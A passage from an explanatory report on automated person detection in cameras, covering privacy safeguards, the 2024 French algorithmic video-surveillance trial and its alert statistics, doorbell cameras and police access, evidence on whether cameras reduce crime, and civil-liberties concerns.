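| Short retention | Older footage | None for live alerts |
| Hardware that cannot store images | Recordings | No pictures for checking or retraining |
| Outside audit | Nothing directly, but it can expose false promises | None |

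Low resolution protects passers-by better than visitors. With the lens assumed earlier, an adult five metres away appears about 15 pixels wide and 45 tall in a picture 160 pixels wide. The face is four pixels wide, far too small to recognise. At half a metre, where someone might lean in to a doorbell, the face is 40 pixels wide and may be recognisable.

The loss of accuracy can be large, as it was when YOLOv8 Nano ran on the Coral accelerator with smaller pictures, although the conversion to 8-bit numbers may explain part of that drop. According to Barr, the home sensors that Apple is reportedly developing also use a very low frame rate. That should make people harder to recognise by their walk, but the sensors could miss someone who passes quickly.

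Thermal sensors form an image from heat, and depth sensors form one from distance. Both work in the dark, but a detector trained on ordinary photographs needs retraining for either. Neither makes people anonymous, because body shape and gait remain visible, and in a household of two that may be enough to tell them apart.

Blurring depends on the software finding the face first. Shaju and colleagues built a system at the University of Galway that transfers the original clips to a desktop program, which blurs faces for ordinary users but shows administrators the unblurred video. This protects visitors from some members of a household but not from whoever administers the system. The team did not measure how many faces the program missed. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise people in blurred pictures, according to work that Schappacher-Tilp and colleagues cite, so a solid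 block over the face is safer.

The Galway system also records only when something moves, which cut ten minutes of video from 28.5 to 5.25 megabytes. Most of that reduction comes from discarding footage in which nothing happens, so it does little to protect people who walk past.

A mask blacks out part of the image before the camera stores or analyses it. The detection zones described earlier only make the software ignore certain boxes, so the recording still shows the neighbour's garden. A mask needs careful placement, because one over the pavement can also cover the legs of someone at the gate. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed people far more often when their legs were hidden, and a mask probably has a similar effect.

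With end-to-end encryption, only the owner's devices hold the key, so the camera's maker can store the video but can't watch it or give the police a readable copy. The maker's server also can't search the video for people, so detection has to run at home. Local processing is therefore useful even for someone who wants a cloud backup.

Short retention protects people only if the footage is actually deleted. Nancy Guthrie disappeared from her Arizona home in February 2026. Her Nest doorbell keeps about three hours of event video without a subscription, according to Tom's Guide's *How did the FBI get Nancy Guthrie's Google Nest camera footage*. The local sheriff said that newer data had overwritten the recording, but nine days after her family reported her missing, the FBI released video from the doorbell. The FBI's director said it came from "residual data located in backend systems". Jim Jones,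 a digital forensics expert, told NPR that deleted data may survive until something else overwrites it, as Michigan Public reported. The leftover data helped an investigation, but the case also shows that footage can outlast its retention limit.

Hardware can give a stronger guarantee than a setting. A sensor that runs the detector itself could send only labels and boxes, with no connection through which a picture could leave. The camera module in the Graz prototype can run a detector on its sensor, but the team used the separate accelerator because it is more powerful, so full frames still reach the Raspberry Pi. Without pictures, though, the owner can't check whether a reported person was a burglar or a coat on a washing line.

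An outside audit can test whether the other protections work, but it helps only if the company acts on the results. According to the FTC, Ring still accepted passwords such as "abcd1234" after an outside firm warned it about its weak password rules. An audit also covers only the software version the auditors examined. The next update may change the software, and a visitor at the door can't tell which version the camera is running.

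## What happened when person detection was deployed?

The best evidence from real use comes from France, where police, two transport operators and one town tested detection software on public cameras in 2024. The software was fairly good at finding people in forbidden zones, but hardly any of its alerts led to an intervention. The Comité d'évaluation, a committee set up by law, evaluated the trial and published counts of true and false alerts in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025).

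### What the 2023 Olympics law allowed

The law dates from 19 May 2023 and formed part of France's preparations for the Paris Olympics. Until 31 March 2025, it allowed software to analyse live video at large sports, leisure and cultural gatherings and on the public transport serving them. Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, list the eight things that the software could look for:

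- a person or vehicle in a forbidden zone
- a person or vehicle moving in the wrong direction
- too dense a crowd
- a sudden crowd movement
- a person on the ground after a fall
- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a fire

The law banned face recognition, all other use of biometric data, and linking the software to other databases of personal data. A person had to check each alert, because an alert alone could not justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use for up to a month at a time.

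The Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP, the national railway SNCF and the town of Cannes took part in the trial. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. The trial covered about 800 cameras at its peak, and the software contracts cost nearly €0.9 million, or roughly €1,100 per camera.

RATP, SNCF and Cannes used cameras they already had, and the Paris police also put up their own at several sites, some on balconies, roofs and masts. The video was analysed on servers rather than cheap boards, so the trial does not show how fast an edge device would be or what it would cost. But many of the trial's errors came from camera height, lighting and the placing of detection zones, which affect a camera over a garden path in much the same way.

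### Results by type of alert

Before each use, staff drew the detection zones on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre. An alert gave only the camera, the time and the type of event. The software did not mark the cause, so the operator had to find it in the ordinary video. RATP wanted the software to mark it, but SNCF preferred its staff to judge the picture without a hint.

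The table gives the main counts from the Comité d'évaluation, with the percentages calculated from them.

| Type of alert | Operator and period | Alerts | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 79% |
| Forbidden zone | SNCF, six deployments | 893 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 90% |
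| Crowd density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 100% |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 100% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 22% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six deployments | 629 | 33% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 57% |

These percentages measure precision, and each operator judged its own alerts by its own rules. The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. The committee was only partly independent. Its chair and half of its structure were independent, but the other half consisted of the organisations using the software and other official bodies. Both halves approved the chapter on technical performance.

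SNCF, one of the operators, can't be right that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. That would be at least 792 correct alerts. Only 102 of its abandoned-object alerts and 5 of its density alerts were correct, so at least 685 intrusion alerts would also have to be correct. But SNCF counted only 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six deployments, including the Olympics. The true share was therefore at most 78%, and it may have been as low as 59%.

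### People in forbidden zones

Detecting intrusions was the most useful function. For example, SNCF's system found people crossing the tracks and people who had entered a closed area to urinate.

Perspective caused many of the false alarms. A camera's picture is flat, so the head and chest of someone standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track. Checking only the bottom edge of a person's bounding box should prevent many of these errors. It may not work for someone sitting on the platform edge, who is in danger even though the camera shows them partly on the platform. The operators had to redraw their zones several times to distinguish people sitting on the edge from people standing safely.

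Shadows, reflections and passengers stepping off trains also set off alerts. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue, branches, animals and insects did the same. Detection worked better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than outdoors, and much worse at night, even with infrared. Staff had set up many cameras in fine weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, they had to switch some off.

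Many correct alerts were useless because the person detected was allowed to be there. In Cannes, everyone the software found in a forbidden zone during the film festival was a security guard at the festival hall. RATP had 1,222 correct intrusion alerts during the Olympics, and staff considered 11 of them worth passing on to the security control room.

### Crowds

The high precision for crowd density partly reflects cautious settings. To trigger an alert, operators often required more than ten people at a density of over five per square metre, a very tight crowd. With such a threshold, Cannes received no density alerts during its festival. SNCF's perfect score is based on only five alerts, which is compatible with a true precision as low as 55%.

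Counting became difficult when people stood close together. High cameras made it harder to tell people apart, while cameras close to the crowd showed only parts of bodies. Detection also depended on where the cameras pointed. After crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set to measure density had a view of the crowd.

Detection of sudden crowd movements remains almost untested. RATP set the speed needed to trigger an alert so high that it received none during the Games, and the Paris police recorded two alerts during the Paralympics. The committee reports that the software could flag a group walking calmly in one direction as a rush.

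### People on the ground, bags and weapons

Detection of people on the ground failed. In the Paris police's first tests, the software confused a fallen person with any object of similar size, and the police dropped the function before using the system operationally. In Cannes, it mistook the pavement for a person. It also couldn't tell someone who had fallen from someone who had chosen to lie down. This is the trial's most discouraging result for a camera meant to get help for an elderly person, although the pictures came from busy public places and detection might be easier in a bedroom.

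Abandoned-bag detection produced the most false alarms in stations, often because the software had missed a person. The software was meant to report a bag when nobody had been near it for some time, such as a minute. It could overlook an owner who was sitting down, wore clothes the colour of the wall or had their legs hidden behind luggage, and then report the bag as abandoned. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that hidden legs made people harder to detect in street pictures. The station software also reported seated people, particularly homeless people, as objects.

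The ban on identification made abandoned bags harder to detect, because the software couldn't distinguish an owner returning to a bag from a stranger walking past it. The committee asked whether a future law should allow matching people by clothing colour. This would make the alarm more accurate, but it would also make the camera more intrusive, because such matching is a form of re-identification.

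Of SNCF's 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics, 168 were wrong. Station furniture caused 94 of these errors, and puddles, reflections and light caused 35. Another 81 alerts were correct detections of cleaning equipment, which was of no interest. The remaining 21 (8%) were relevant.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At first, the software mistook outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose for guns, and missed some police weapons worn close to the body. After staff chose lower cameras and improved the settings, it detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, but it also flagged toy pistols.

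### Two alarms a minute in Cannes

Results differed most between sites. During the Cannes festival, 17 cameras raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days. That is about 2,860 a day, or two a minute around the clock, and only one officer was on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 alarms and never got to the other 31%, and none of the alarms required anyone to go and look.

RATP's system raised 2,085 alerts in 20 days of the Olympics while monitoring 300 video streams at a time. Each camera averaged 0.35 alerts a day, compared with 168 in Cannes. RATP's system raised about 26 false alerts a day, or one per camera every 12 days.

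The difference of several hundred times between Cannes and RATP can't be attributed to software alone, because the conditions also differed. Cannes had four days to set up its cameras, several of which were too high, and pointed them at crowded streets. RATP had ten days before the Olympics, worked in enclosed stations and used cautious thresholds. After Cannes raised its thresholds, officers found the number of alerts much easier to handle, although many were still wrong. The software did not learn from use in either place, so users' experience and the new settings probably account for most of the improvement.

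### From alerts to interventions

The software led the Paris police to intervene once, after an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, and SNCF to intervene seven times. RATP's operators passed 62 cases to the control room over the whole trial, and a few led staff to intervene. In Cannes, officers responded to one weapon alert at the Christmas market and found a blunt sword that someone had won at a funfair stall.

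These numbers are low partly because the setting was unusual. So many police, soldiers and volunteers were on site during the Olympics that they usually saw a problem before a camera operator did. At one stadium, the police had pointed a camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding. The software was most useful on a large, uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had no permanent patrols but had cyclists close enough to respond. SNCF left the software off in stations where nobody could have arrived in time.

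Dumont and de La Gontrie point out that an alert can also be useful even when no one intervenes, because it directs an operator's attention to the right screen. The trial did not measure how often operators would have noticed the same thing without the alert.

### Civil liberties and the decision to continue

The committee concluded that neither the design nor the use of the system, in its existing form, infringed civil liberties. It found no use of the software outside the legal limits and no discrimination. But it found that the Paris police had published the authorisation for the start of the Olympics five days late, which made it harder to challenge in court. Many posters announcing the cameras were too small to notice, and SNCF's web page about the trial had 32 visitors during the Olympics. The committee also warned that people might get used to this kind of surveillance.

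La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, opposed the whole exercise and told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing the technology, that the authorities already planned to make it permanent, and that it would open the way to face and emotion recognition. It also argued that a person's outline could count as biometric data. The committee considered the practice lawful for now but acknowledged that this was disputed.

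Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial with stronger safeguards, including better training and public information. But more time alone would not settle whether to keep the system, because the main thing missing was data on missed incidents.

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a transport-security bill. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected the extension because it had no connection with that bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a submission to the Council. The law for the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps then renewed the trial until 2027.

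Article 50 of RIPOST, a broader security law, has since extended the trial to 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The law took effect after the Constitutional Council struck down some of its other provisions, according to Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d'azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026). Article 50 also allows the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, even when no special gathering is taking place. Each authorisation can last three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat persists. In September 2026 the list of places was still unknown.

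La Quadrature du Net was right that the system would outlast the Olympics, but its prediction about face recognition has not come true in this programme so far. The committee's favourable view applied to short deployments at particular gatherings, and it doesn't automatically cover a camera that can run all year outside a public building.

### A London Underground station

Transport for London ran a similar trial at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. Eleven algorithms analysed live video from the station's cameras to detect people on the tracks, fare evasion, weapons and aggressive behaviour, among other things. The software raised more than 44,000 alerts, about 120 a day, and sent 19,000 of them to station staff in real time. These totals do not show how many alerts were correct.

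Most of the details became public only through a freedom-of-information request by the magazine WIRED. *London Underground Is Testing Real-Time AI Surveillance Tools to Spot Crime* (Matt Burgess, 2024) reports from the released documents that the software flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare evaders, and that it could not tell folding bicycles from ordinary ones. The developers lacked enough examples to train a detector for aggression, so they had the software look for raised arms instead, although people also raise their arms to wave or surrender.

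At first, the trial's system blurred faces, but after about six months Transport for London began to unblur the faces of people suspected of not paying. The trial was presented largely as a safety measure, but it produced mostly records of suspected fare evaders. Fare evasion accounted for some 26,000 alerts, more than 300 on some days, and the team set the system to acknowledge these automatically because staff couldn't respond to so many.

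### Home cameras and the police

There is no public register of home cameras, so sales are a rough guide to how many are in use. The market-research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that Ring sold about 1.4 million video doorbells in 2020. Doorbells on even a small share of homes can cover a street, because each one often also films the pavement and the house opposite.

Ring's links with the police have changed several times. Its Neighbors app lets residents share clips and warnings, and police departments can join. At first, officers could ask camera owners near a crime for video by private email, but from June 2021 they had to post such requests publicly in the app. Amazon told US Senator Edward Markey in July 2022 that 2,161 law-enforcement agencies were using the app. It also said Ring had given police video without the owner's consent 11 times that year, in what it called emergencies.

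In January 2024 Ring removed the tool police used to request footage from camera owners, but brought a version back in 2025 as Community Requests. Police now send requests through Axon, a company that makes body cameras and stores digital evidence. Owners can ignore a request, and Ring says the police do not learn who received it.

In October 2025 Ring announced a second route for such requests through Flock Safety, which makes number-plate readers. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it advertised Search Party, a feature that searches video from neighbours' outdoor cameras for a lost dog. Many viewers thought it could search for people just as well. Days later, Ring and Flock cancelled their partnership. They said that the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected, that it had never started, and that no Ring customer's video had gone to Flock. The cancellation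 did not affect Ring's arrangement with Axon.

### What recurred, and what nobody measured

In all these deployments, the number of alerts depended heavily on how much work staff could handle. RATP and Cannes raised their thresholds to reduce their operators' workload, and Transport for London stopped asking staff to respond to fare alerts. Matching alerts to staff capacity is reasonable, but the higher thresholds may also have suppressed alerts about real incidents.

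The purposes also tended to widen once the cameras and software were in place, in three cases without requiring new cameras. In France, use expanded from large gatherings to public buildings. At Willesden Green, faces that had been blurred were made visible. Ring expanded from reporting visitors to searching a neighbourhood's video.

The French evidence is weakest on missed detections. SNCF searched its incident records and found no case that the software should have caught but missed, but those records include only incidents that someone noticed. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols, and the police confirmed at the committee's request that no others had entered the zone that day, but two patrols are far too few to estimate recall.

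A proper test would have needed only about sixty staged intrusions to measure recall to within ten percentage points, if the true recall is around 80%. The committee had asked for staged tests of this kind. RATP considered one for crowd movements, using its own staff in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law's limits on surveillance allowed the software to run without a public gathering.

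The French trial also lacked a comparison group. An operator could have measured what the software added by switching it on for randomly chosen shifts and comparing how many incidents staff found, and how quickly, with and without it. RATP reported that its response time after an alert had halved, but the committee's report gives no times to support this. Even basic counts of false alerts and missed visitors are hard to find for home cameras.

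## Does camera monitoring reduce crime?

Public cameras reduce crime modestly on average, mainly theft and drug offences. The effect seems larger where staff watch the footage live. The evidence on doorbell cameras is too weak to show any effect. No published controlled study appears to isolate what automatic person detection adds to an ordinary camera.

### Deterrence, response and identification

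A camera can deter an offender, help someone respond while the crime is still going on, or help the police identify the offender afterwards. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez (2025), in *Police video surveillance and crime*, describe deterrence with a standard economic model. A person commits a crime if

(1 − p) × U₁ + p × U₂ > U₀

Here p is the chance of getting caught, U₁ is the value of the crime to an offender who gets away, U₂ is its value to one who is caught, and U₀ is the value of not committing it. Suppose a stolen bicycle is worth $200 to a thief, getting caught is as bad as losing $1,800, and walking past is worth nothing. The thief then expects to gain from stealing the bicycle as long as p is below 10%. A camera that raises the thief's estimate of p from 8% to 12% prevents the theft.

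Person detection alone should do little to deter thieves, because they respond to the risk they perceive, and a camera with a detector looks the same as one without. A lamp or spoken warning triggered by the detector might change that. Detection also helps only a little with identification, because it makes the relevant footage faster to find but doesn't make faces any sharper. It should help most with response, since software can watch every camera all night.

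An alert is useful only if somebody can act on it. The *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) summarises a 2005 study of thirteen English camera schemes, in which control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Operators who saw a crime happening could only dial 999, and their calls got no priority. In the French trial, hardly any alerts led to an intervention.

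### What 76 studies of public cameras found

The main evidence comes from Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies (CCTV, or closed-circuit television, is the usual term for such cameras). They combined 76 evaluations. Each had to compare crime before and after installation, both in the area with cameras and in a comparison area without them. The effect size is a ratio:

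(crimes before × comparison crimes after) / (crimes after × comparison crimes before)

If crime falls from 100 to 79 offences in the area with cameras and from 100 to 90 in the comparison area, the ratio is (100 × 90) / (79 × 100) = 1.14. The area with cameras then has 12% fewer crimes than if crime there had fallen only as much as in the comparison area. The average ratio across the 76 studies was also 1.14, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.22, or a reduction of 7% to 18%. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* reports the same result as a 13% reduction, and Gaffney and colleagues, who convert the ratio differently, report it as 10.1%.

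| Setting or type of scheme | Studies | Crime compared with areas without cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Housing complexes | 10 | Significantly lower in two studies |
| City and town centres | 33 | No significant difference overall |
| Public transport | 4 | No significant difference in any study |
| Staff actively watch the cameras | 54 | 15% lower |
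| Cameras plus several other measures | 14 | 34% lower |
| Cameras alone | 36 | No significant difference |

Drug offences fell by 20%, and vehicle and property crime each fell by 14%. Violence and disorder did not change significantly. The city-centre result depends on the method. The reviewers found a 17% reduction there when they pooled only the largest effect from each study, which Piza described to SecurityWorldMarket as an upper bound.

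The difference between watched and unwatched cameras matters most for person detection, because a detector is a cheap way to watch a camera. Schemes without active watching had an average ratio of 1.02, indistinguishable from no effect. However, schemes were not randomly assigned to be watched. Thirty of the 54 watched schemes were British, British schemes reduced crime by about a fifth on average, and the review contains no British scheme known to have run unwatched. Part of the apparent benefit of watching may therefore come from something else about Britain. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, also found a significant effect in Baltimore, Chicago and Washington where cameras were concentrated and trained staff watched them routinely.

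Reviewers disagree about how far to trust the meta-analysis. The College of Policing rates the evidence of impact "very strong". Gaffney and colleagues rate the meta-analysis "low" on a standard checklist and note that it does not assess each study's risk of bias. They also report that chance does not explain 86% of the variation between the studies' results, which makes the average a poor forecast for any particular street.

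Studies with stricter designs partly reverse this pattern. A 2017 review by Alexandrie was limited to seven randomised or natural experiments, in which chance or outside circumstances decided where the cameras went. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, the review found crime reductions of 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, but none in parking facilities. The large effect that other studies found in car parks may therefore be partly due to the lighting, fencing and guards often added along with the cameras.

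### Newer studies and the question of displacement

Cameras may move crime to nearby streets, which would appear as a drop in crime if a study measured only the watched street. In the 2019 meta-analysis, 50 studies also covered neighbouring areas. Six of them found this displacement, while 15 found that crime fell in the neighbouring area as well.

*The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime* (Gómez, Mejía and Tobón, 2020) tests whether cameras deter crime in Medellín, Colombia, where the choice of camera sites was close to random. The city hired no extra people to watch the cameras, and prosecutors could not use the footage, so the cameras could work only by deterring offenders. According to Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, reported crime fell by 19% and did not move to nearby streets. A similar study in Montevideo found a 20% fall, also without displacement.

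Results from Ecuador are less encouraging. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez divided the areas around 4,730 police cameras into squares of 100 by 100 metres and mapped 447,000 property crimes reported from 2014 to 2019. In squares that received a camera, crime fell by about 33% compared with squares more than 500 metres away. The effect shrank with distance, and crime rose beyond 300 metres, which is also the cameras' maximum range, so displacement is a convincing explanation. The net reduction was 12%, or about 5,800 crimes a year. The true reduction is smaller if some offenders moved more than 500 metres away, because they would have raised crime in the comparison squares.

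In *Keeping an eye on the villain*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, which would hide any benefit, so they used differences in camera numbers that came from already having a camera manufacturer nearby. Crime fell more steeply in cities with denser camera networks, especially crime visible in public. They estimated a cost of about $6,373 per crime prevented. They assume that a local camera industry affects crime only through cameras, so the results could be misleading if these cities also grew richer or changed their policing.

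The effect may also wear off. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025), in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?*, followed a camera scheme in Newark, New Jersey, for eleven years. Car theft fell significantly only in the third and fourth years, and the effect later faded. Robbery may have moved elsewhere early in the study and theft from cars late in it, but neither result was statistically significant. A study that tests several crimes over several periods will sometimes find a significant result by chance, so this one is weak evidence in either direction. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's rating site, had already rated the city's police-monitored cameras "Ineffective" based on two earlier studies.

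France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, also described the effectiveness of public cameras as "insufficiently measured" in *Les polices municipales* (2020). In the local cases it examined, the court found no overall correlation between the presence of cameras and the level of street crime, or the share of crimes that police solve, in a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Rapport de la cour des comptes sur les polices municipales*. The national police and gendarmerie told the court that they value the cameras for investigations and for keeping order at events. Towns with more crime have more reason to install cameras, so the missing correlation doesn't prove that cameras are useless, but it is evidence against a large and obvious effect.

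Crime is hard to measure in all these studies because a camera can reveal crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported. Recorded crime may therefore rise while actual crime falls. In Milwaukee, recorded crime rose at junctions with cameras compared with others, and Robin, Peterson and Lawrence think these newly revealed crimes are the likely reason. They also found only limited evidence that the cameras helped police solve crimes. Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez partly avoided the measurement problem by also analysing 2.2 million emergency calls, which showed a similar pattern.

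### Doorbell cameras

The best-known claim about home cameras comes from a 2015 pilot in Los Angeles. Ring donated 500 video doorbells to two neighbourhoods, and a police captain told ABC7 that burglaries fell by 55% in the second half of the year. Ring's *Keeping More Neighborhoods Safe* presents this figure as proof that its product reduces crime even when installed on just 10% of homes.

A later police analysis found a smaller reduction, with 21% fewer burglaries in the ten months from July 2015 than in the year before, according to MIT Technology Review. The police adjusted this figure to 42% because burglaries had risen in the surrounding area. Half of the reported reduction therefore depends on which area they chose for comparison, and they did not share their full method. Ring gave the magazine no data.

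The timing is a more serious fault. The police started the pilot after "a spike in home burglaries", according to their announcement, LAPD (2016). Suppose a neighbourhood normally has 12 burglaries in six months and then has 20. If the next six months are normal, burglaries fall by 40% even if no doorbells are installed. Nobody chose the homes or neighbourhoods at random, either, and publicity and extra police attention may also have affected burglaries.

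Independent checks have not supported Ring's claim. Techdirt reports that the journalist Cyrus Farivar and the technology site CNET each tried to tie falls in crime to the cameras and could not. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* reports that data MIT Media Lab researchers used to map Ring cameras suggest little or no effect on crime in Los Angeles. It also notes that little research exists. Such checks could easily miss an effect of a few per cent.

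Even if doorbell cameras reduce burglary, each one would prevent few burglaries. Nobody has shown that they achieve the 12% reduction found for public cameras in residential areas. If they did, and 2% of homes were burgled each year, each camera would prevent 0.02 × 0.12 = 0.0024 burglaries a year, or one in about 417 years of use. An $80 camera that lasts five years would cost roughly $6,700 per burglary prevented, not counting electricity and the owner's time. If the burglar goes next door instead, the camera protects its owner without reducing burglaries on the street.

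### Does person detection add anything?

The closest controlled test of automatic video analysis took place in Milwaukee, where the police expanded their network from 42 cameras to 87. Nine of the new cameras read number plates and alerted operators to wanted vehicles. The police also programmed 17 of the network's movable cameras to turn to the centre of the junction and zoom out fully whenever acoustic sensors detected gunfire within 500 feet (about 150 metres). In *Optimizing the Use of Video Technology to Improve Criminal Justice Outcomes*, Lawrence, Peterson and colleagues (2024) compared places with these two technologies to similar places without them and found no significant change in crime. The planners had also discussed software that raises an alert when a person crosses a boundary, but the police did not adopt it. Lawrence and colleagues write that there had been "no rigorous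 evaluations" to guide the use of video analysis.

A working paper by Mourtgos and Adams looks more favourable. It covers 216 US police agencies that introduced fixed number-plate readers at different times. Flock Safety, which makes the readers, puts the resulting fall in vehicle theft at 11%. But the result can't be applied to a detector that reports only that someone is in the yard, because a plate reader checks vehicles against a list of wanted ones.

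Crime research lacks a comparison of cameras with and without detection software, but road safety research comes closer to one. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, compared junctions in a Chinese city that had machine-learning cameras with junctions that had conventional cameras or none. Accidents fell near the machine-learning cameras relative to both. The newer cameras also recorded continuously, so the drop can't all be attributed to the detection software.

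Researchers could test whether person detection reduces crime by installing identical cameras and signs at many sites and assigning the software at random. Cameras in one group would only record, those in a second would send an alert for any motion, and those in a third would send one only when they detected a person. The same guards or owners would have to respond in every group. The difference between the second and third groups would show what person detection adds to a motion alert, and a fourth group without cameras would show whether the cameras, signs and alerts together reduce crime. The researchers should supplement police records with interviews with victims, and also count crimes in neighbouring streets.

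Such a trial needs many incidents. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly burglary risk from p to q, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of homes in each group is about

7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

With p = 2% and q = 1.7%, a reduction of 15%, this comes to about 32,000 homes per group for a year. The Los Angeles pilot had 500 doorbells. A trial at builders' yards or depots would be more practical. If each site had ten intrusions a year, about 65 sites per group would be enough, though more would be needed if a few sites had most of the intrusions.

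### Accidents, falls and feeling safe

Cameras can also have benefits unrelated to crime. Putting machine-learning cameras across an entire Chinese city could have prevented about 1,190 accidents and 496 injuries or deaths, according to INFORMS's *AI Traffic Enforcement Minimizes Crashes Without Shifting Risk, Study Finds*. Amazon told WBUR (2025) that Ring has helped reunite families with missing relatives and pets. Such cases are plausible, but they don't show how often a camera leads to a reunion.

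For someone who falls at home, the benefit would be less time on the floor. A person who lives alone and falls at nine in the evening may lie there until a carer arrives at eight the next morning. An alert within minutes would save almost eleven hours. The Paris police gave up on detecting fallen people after their first tests, but a home camera could use a simpler rule and send a message if nobody has appeared in the kitchen by ten in the morning. This needs only ordinary person detection, but in this example the carer would arrive two hours before the alert. A trial would have to compare the camera with an alarm button worn round the neck, recording the time until help arrives and the number of needless call-outs.

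Cameras can also make people feel safer, whether or not they are safer. Ma and colleagues link denser camera networks to a greater sense of security, and that sense of security to longer working hours. Among migrants in China, however, cameras improved the sense of security only for those with strong social ties, according to the University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals' sense of safety*. Feeling safer can also put people at greater risk if they trust the camera and stop locking their doors.

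## How does constant video analysis affect civil liberties?

Constant video analysis threatens civil liberties most where the camera's owner already knows the people on screen and has power over them, as an employer has over a nanny. In a crowded street, detecting that somebody is there reveals little about any one person unless the operator also identifies people or keeps a searchable archive. Experiments show that people sometimes behave differently when they are watched, but almost none of these experiments studied automatic detection or the lawful activities that critics most want to protect.

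### The falling cost of watching

Stanley (2019), in *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, a report for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sets out the central argument against these systems. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Cameras record far more video than anyone can afford to watch, so most of what people do in front of them remains unknown in practice.
2. This obscurity protects people even where no rule does.
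3. Software can analyse all the video for very little money.
4. The protection will therefore disappear unless lawmakers replace it with rules.

France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH, cites an estimate of 90,000 public security cameras in the country. Its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024) describes a unanimous view that there is far more video than people can watch and analyse.

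A rough calculation supports the third. Suppose a guard costs $20 an hour and can follow ten cameras at once. Watching one camera around the clock then costs $48 a day. A Raspberry Pi 5 with the faster accelerator costs $155, or about 14 cents a day over five years with electricity included, so the guard costs about 350 times as much. But the guard can notice anything unusual, while a person detector only detects whether someone is in view.

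Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report on newer tools that let intelligence officers search video in ordinary language, whereas older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. An officer can now look for two men handing over a bag, or for a car that has passed the same spot several times. The results can be wrong. In a later article, Stanley cites a test of one security company's product in which some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad".

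A person detector makes recorded video much easier to use, even though, as defenders point out, it adds no new pictures to what ordinary cameras already record. An owner who wants to know when a neighbour's guests arrived can scroll through a list of visits in seconds instead of going through hours of video, which the owner would probably do only after a burglary. A camera that detects people and saves nothing would reveal less than an ordinary recorder.

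Another reply is that a detector filters video and so spares people from human viewers. In the earlier example of fifty visits a week, each lasting twenty seconds, a reviewer would see 17 minutes of video instead of 168 hours. Whether this improves privacy depends on how much video people would have watched without the detector. In a control room where guards watch every screen, the filter removes many people from view. At a front door, nobody would have watched the 168 hours, so the alerts lead someone to watch video that would otherwise have gone unseen.

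Defenders also argue that detecting people without identifying them reveals little, which is true in a busy station but not in a private hallway. The same distinction applies to the Graz text log.

The CNCDH accepts that the risk varies between systems. It agrees with France's data protection authority that judging them all together makes no sense, since software that detects a fire affects rights much less than software that follows a person automatically. It made specific objections to the 2024 French trial, arguing, for example, that flagging people for walking in the wrong direction means treating unusual but harmless behavior as suspicious.

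The most careful official defence is the evaluation committee's finding that the trial did not infringe civil liberties. Before the trial, the CNCDH had doubted one of its safeguards, the rule that a person must check every alert. It warned that people tend to follow a computer's recommendations, and that officers would feel extra pressure because the software logged every alert. But operators in the trial acted on very few alerts. However, they had little reason to send anyone with so many police already on site, so the warning may still apply on an ordinary night.

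### Does being watched change what people do?

People who expect to be watched may avoid anything that could get them into trouble, including things they have every right to do. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Stanley imagines two old friends fooling about in the street who stop when they remember that the cameras above them report unusual behaviour. Software that learns what is normal and flags everything else would put particular pressure on people to conform. The CNCDH fears for people's freedom to move about and demonstrate anonymously in public.

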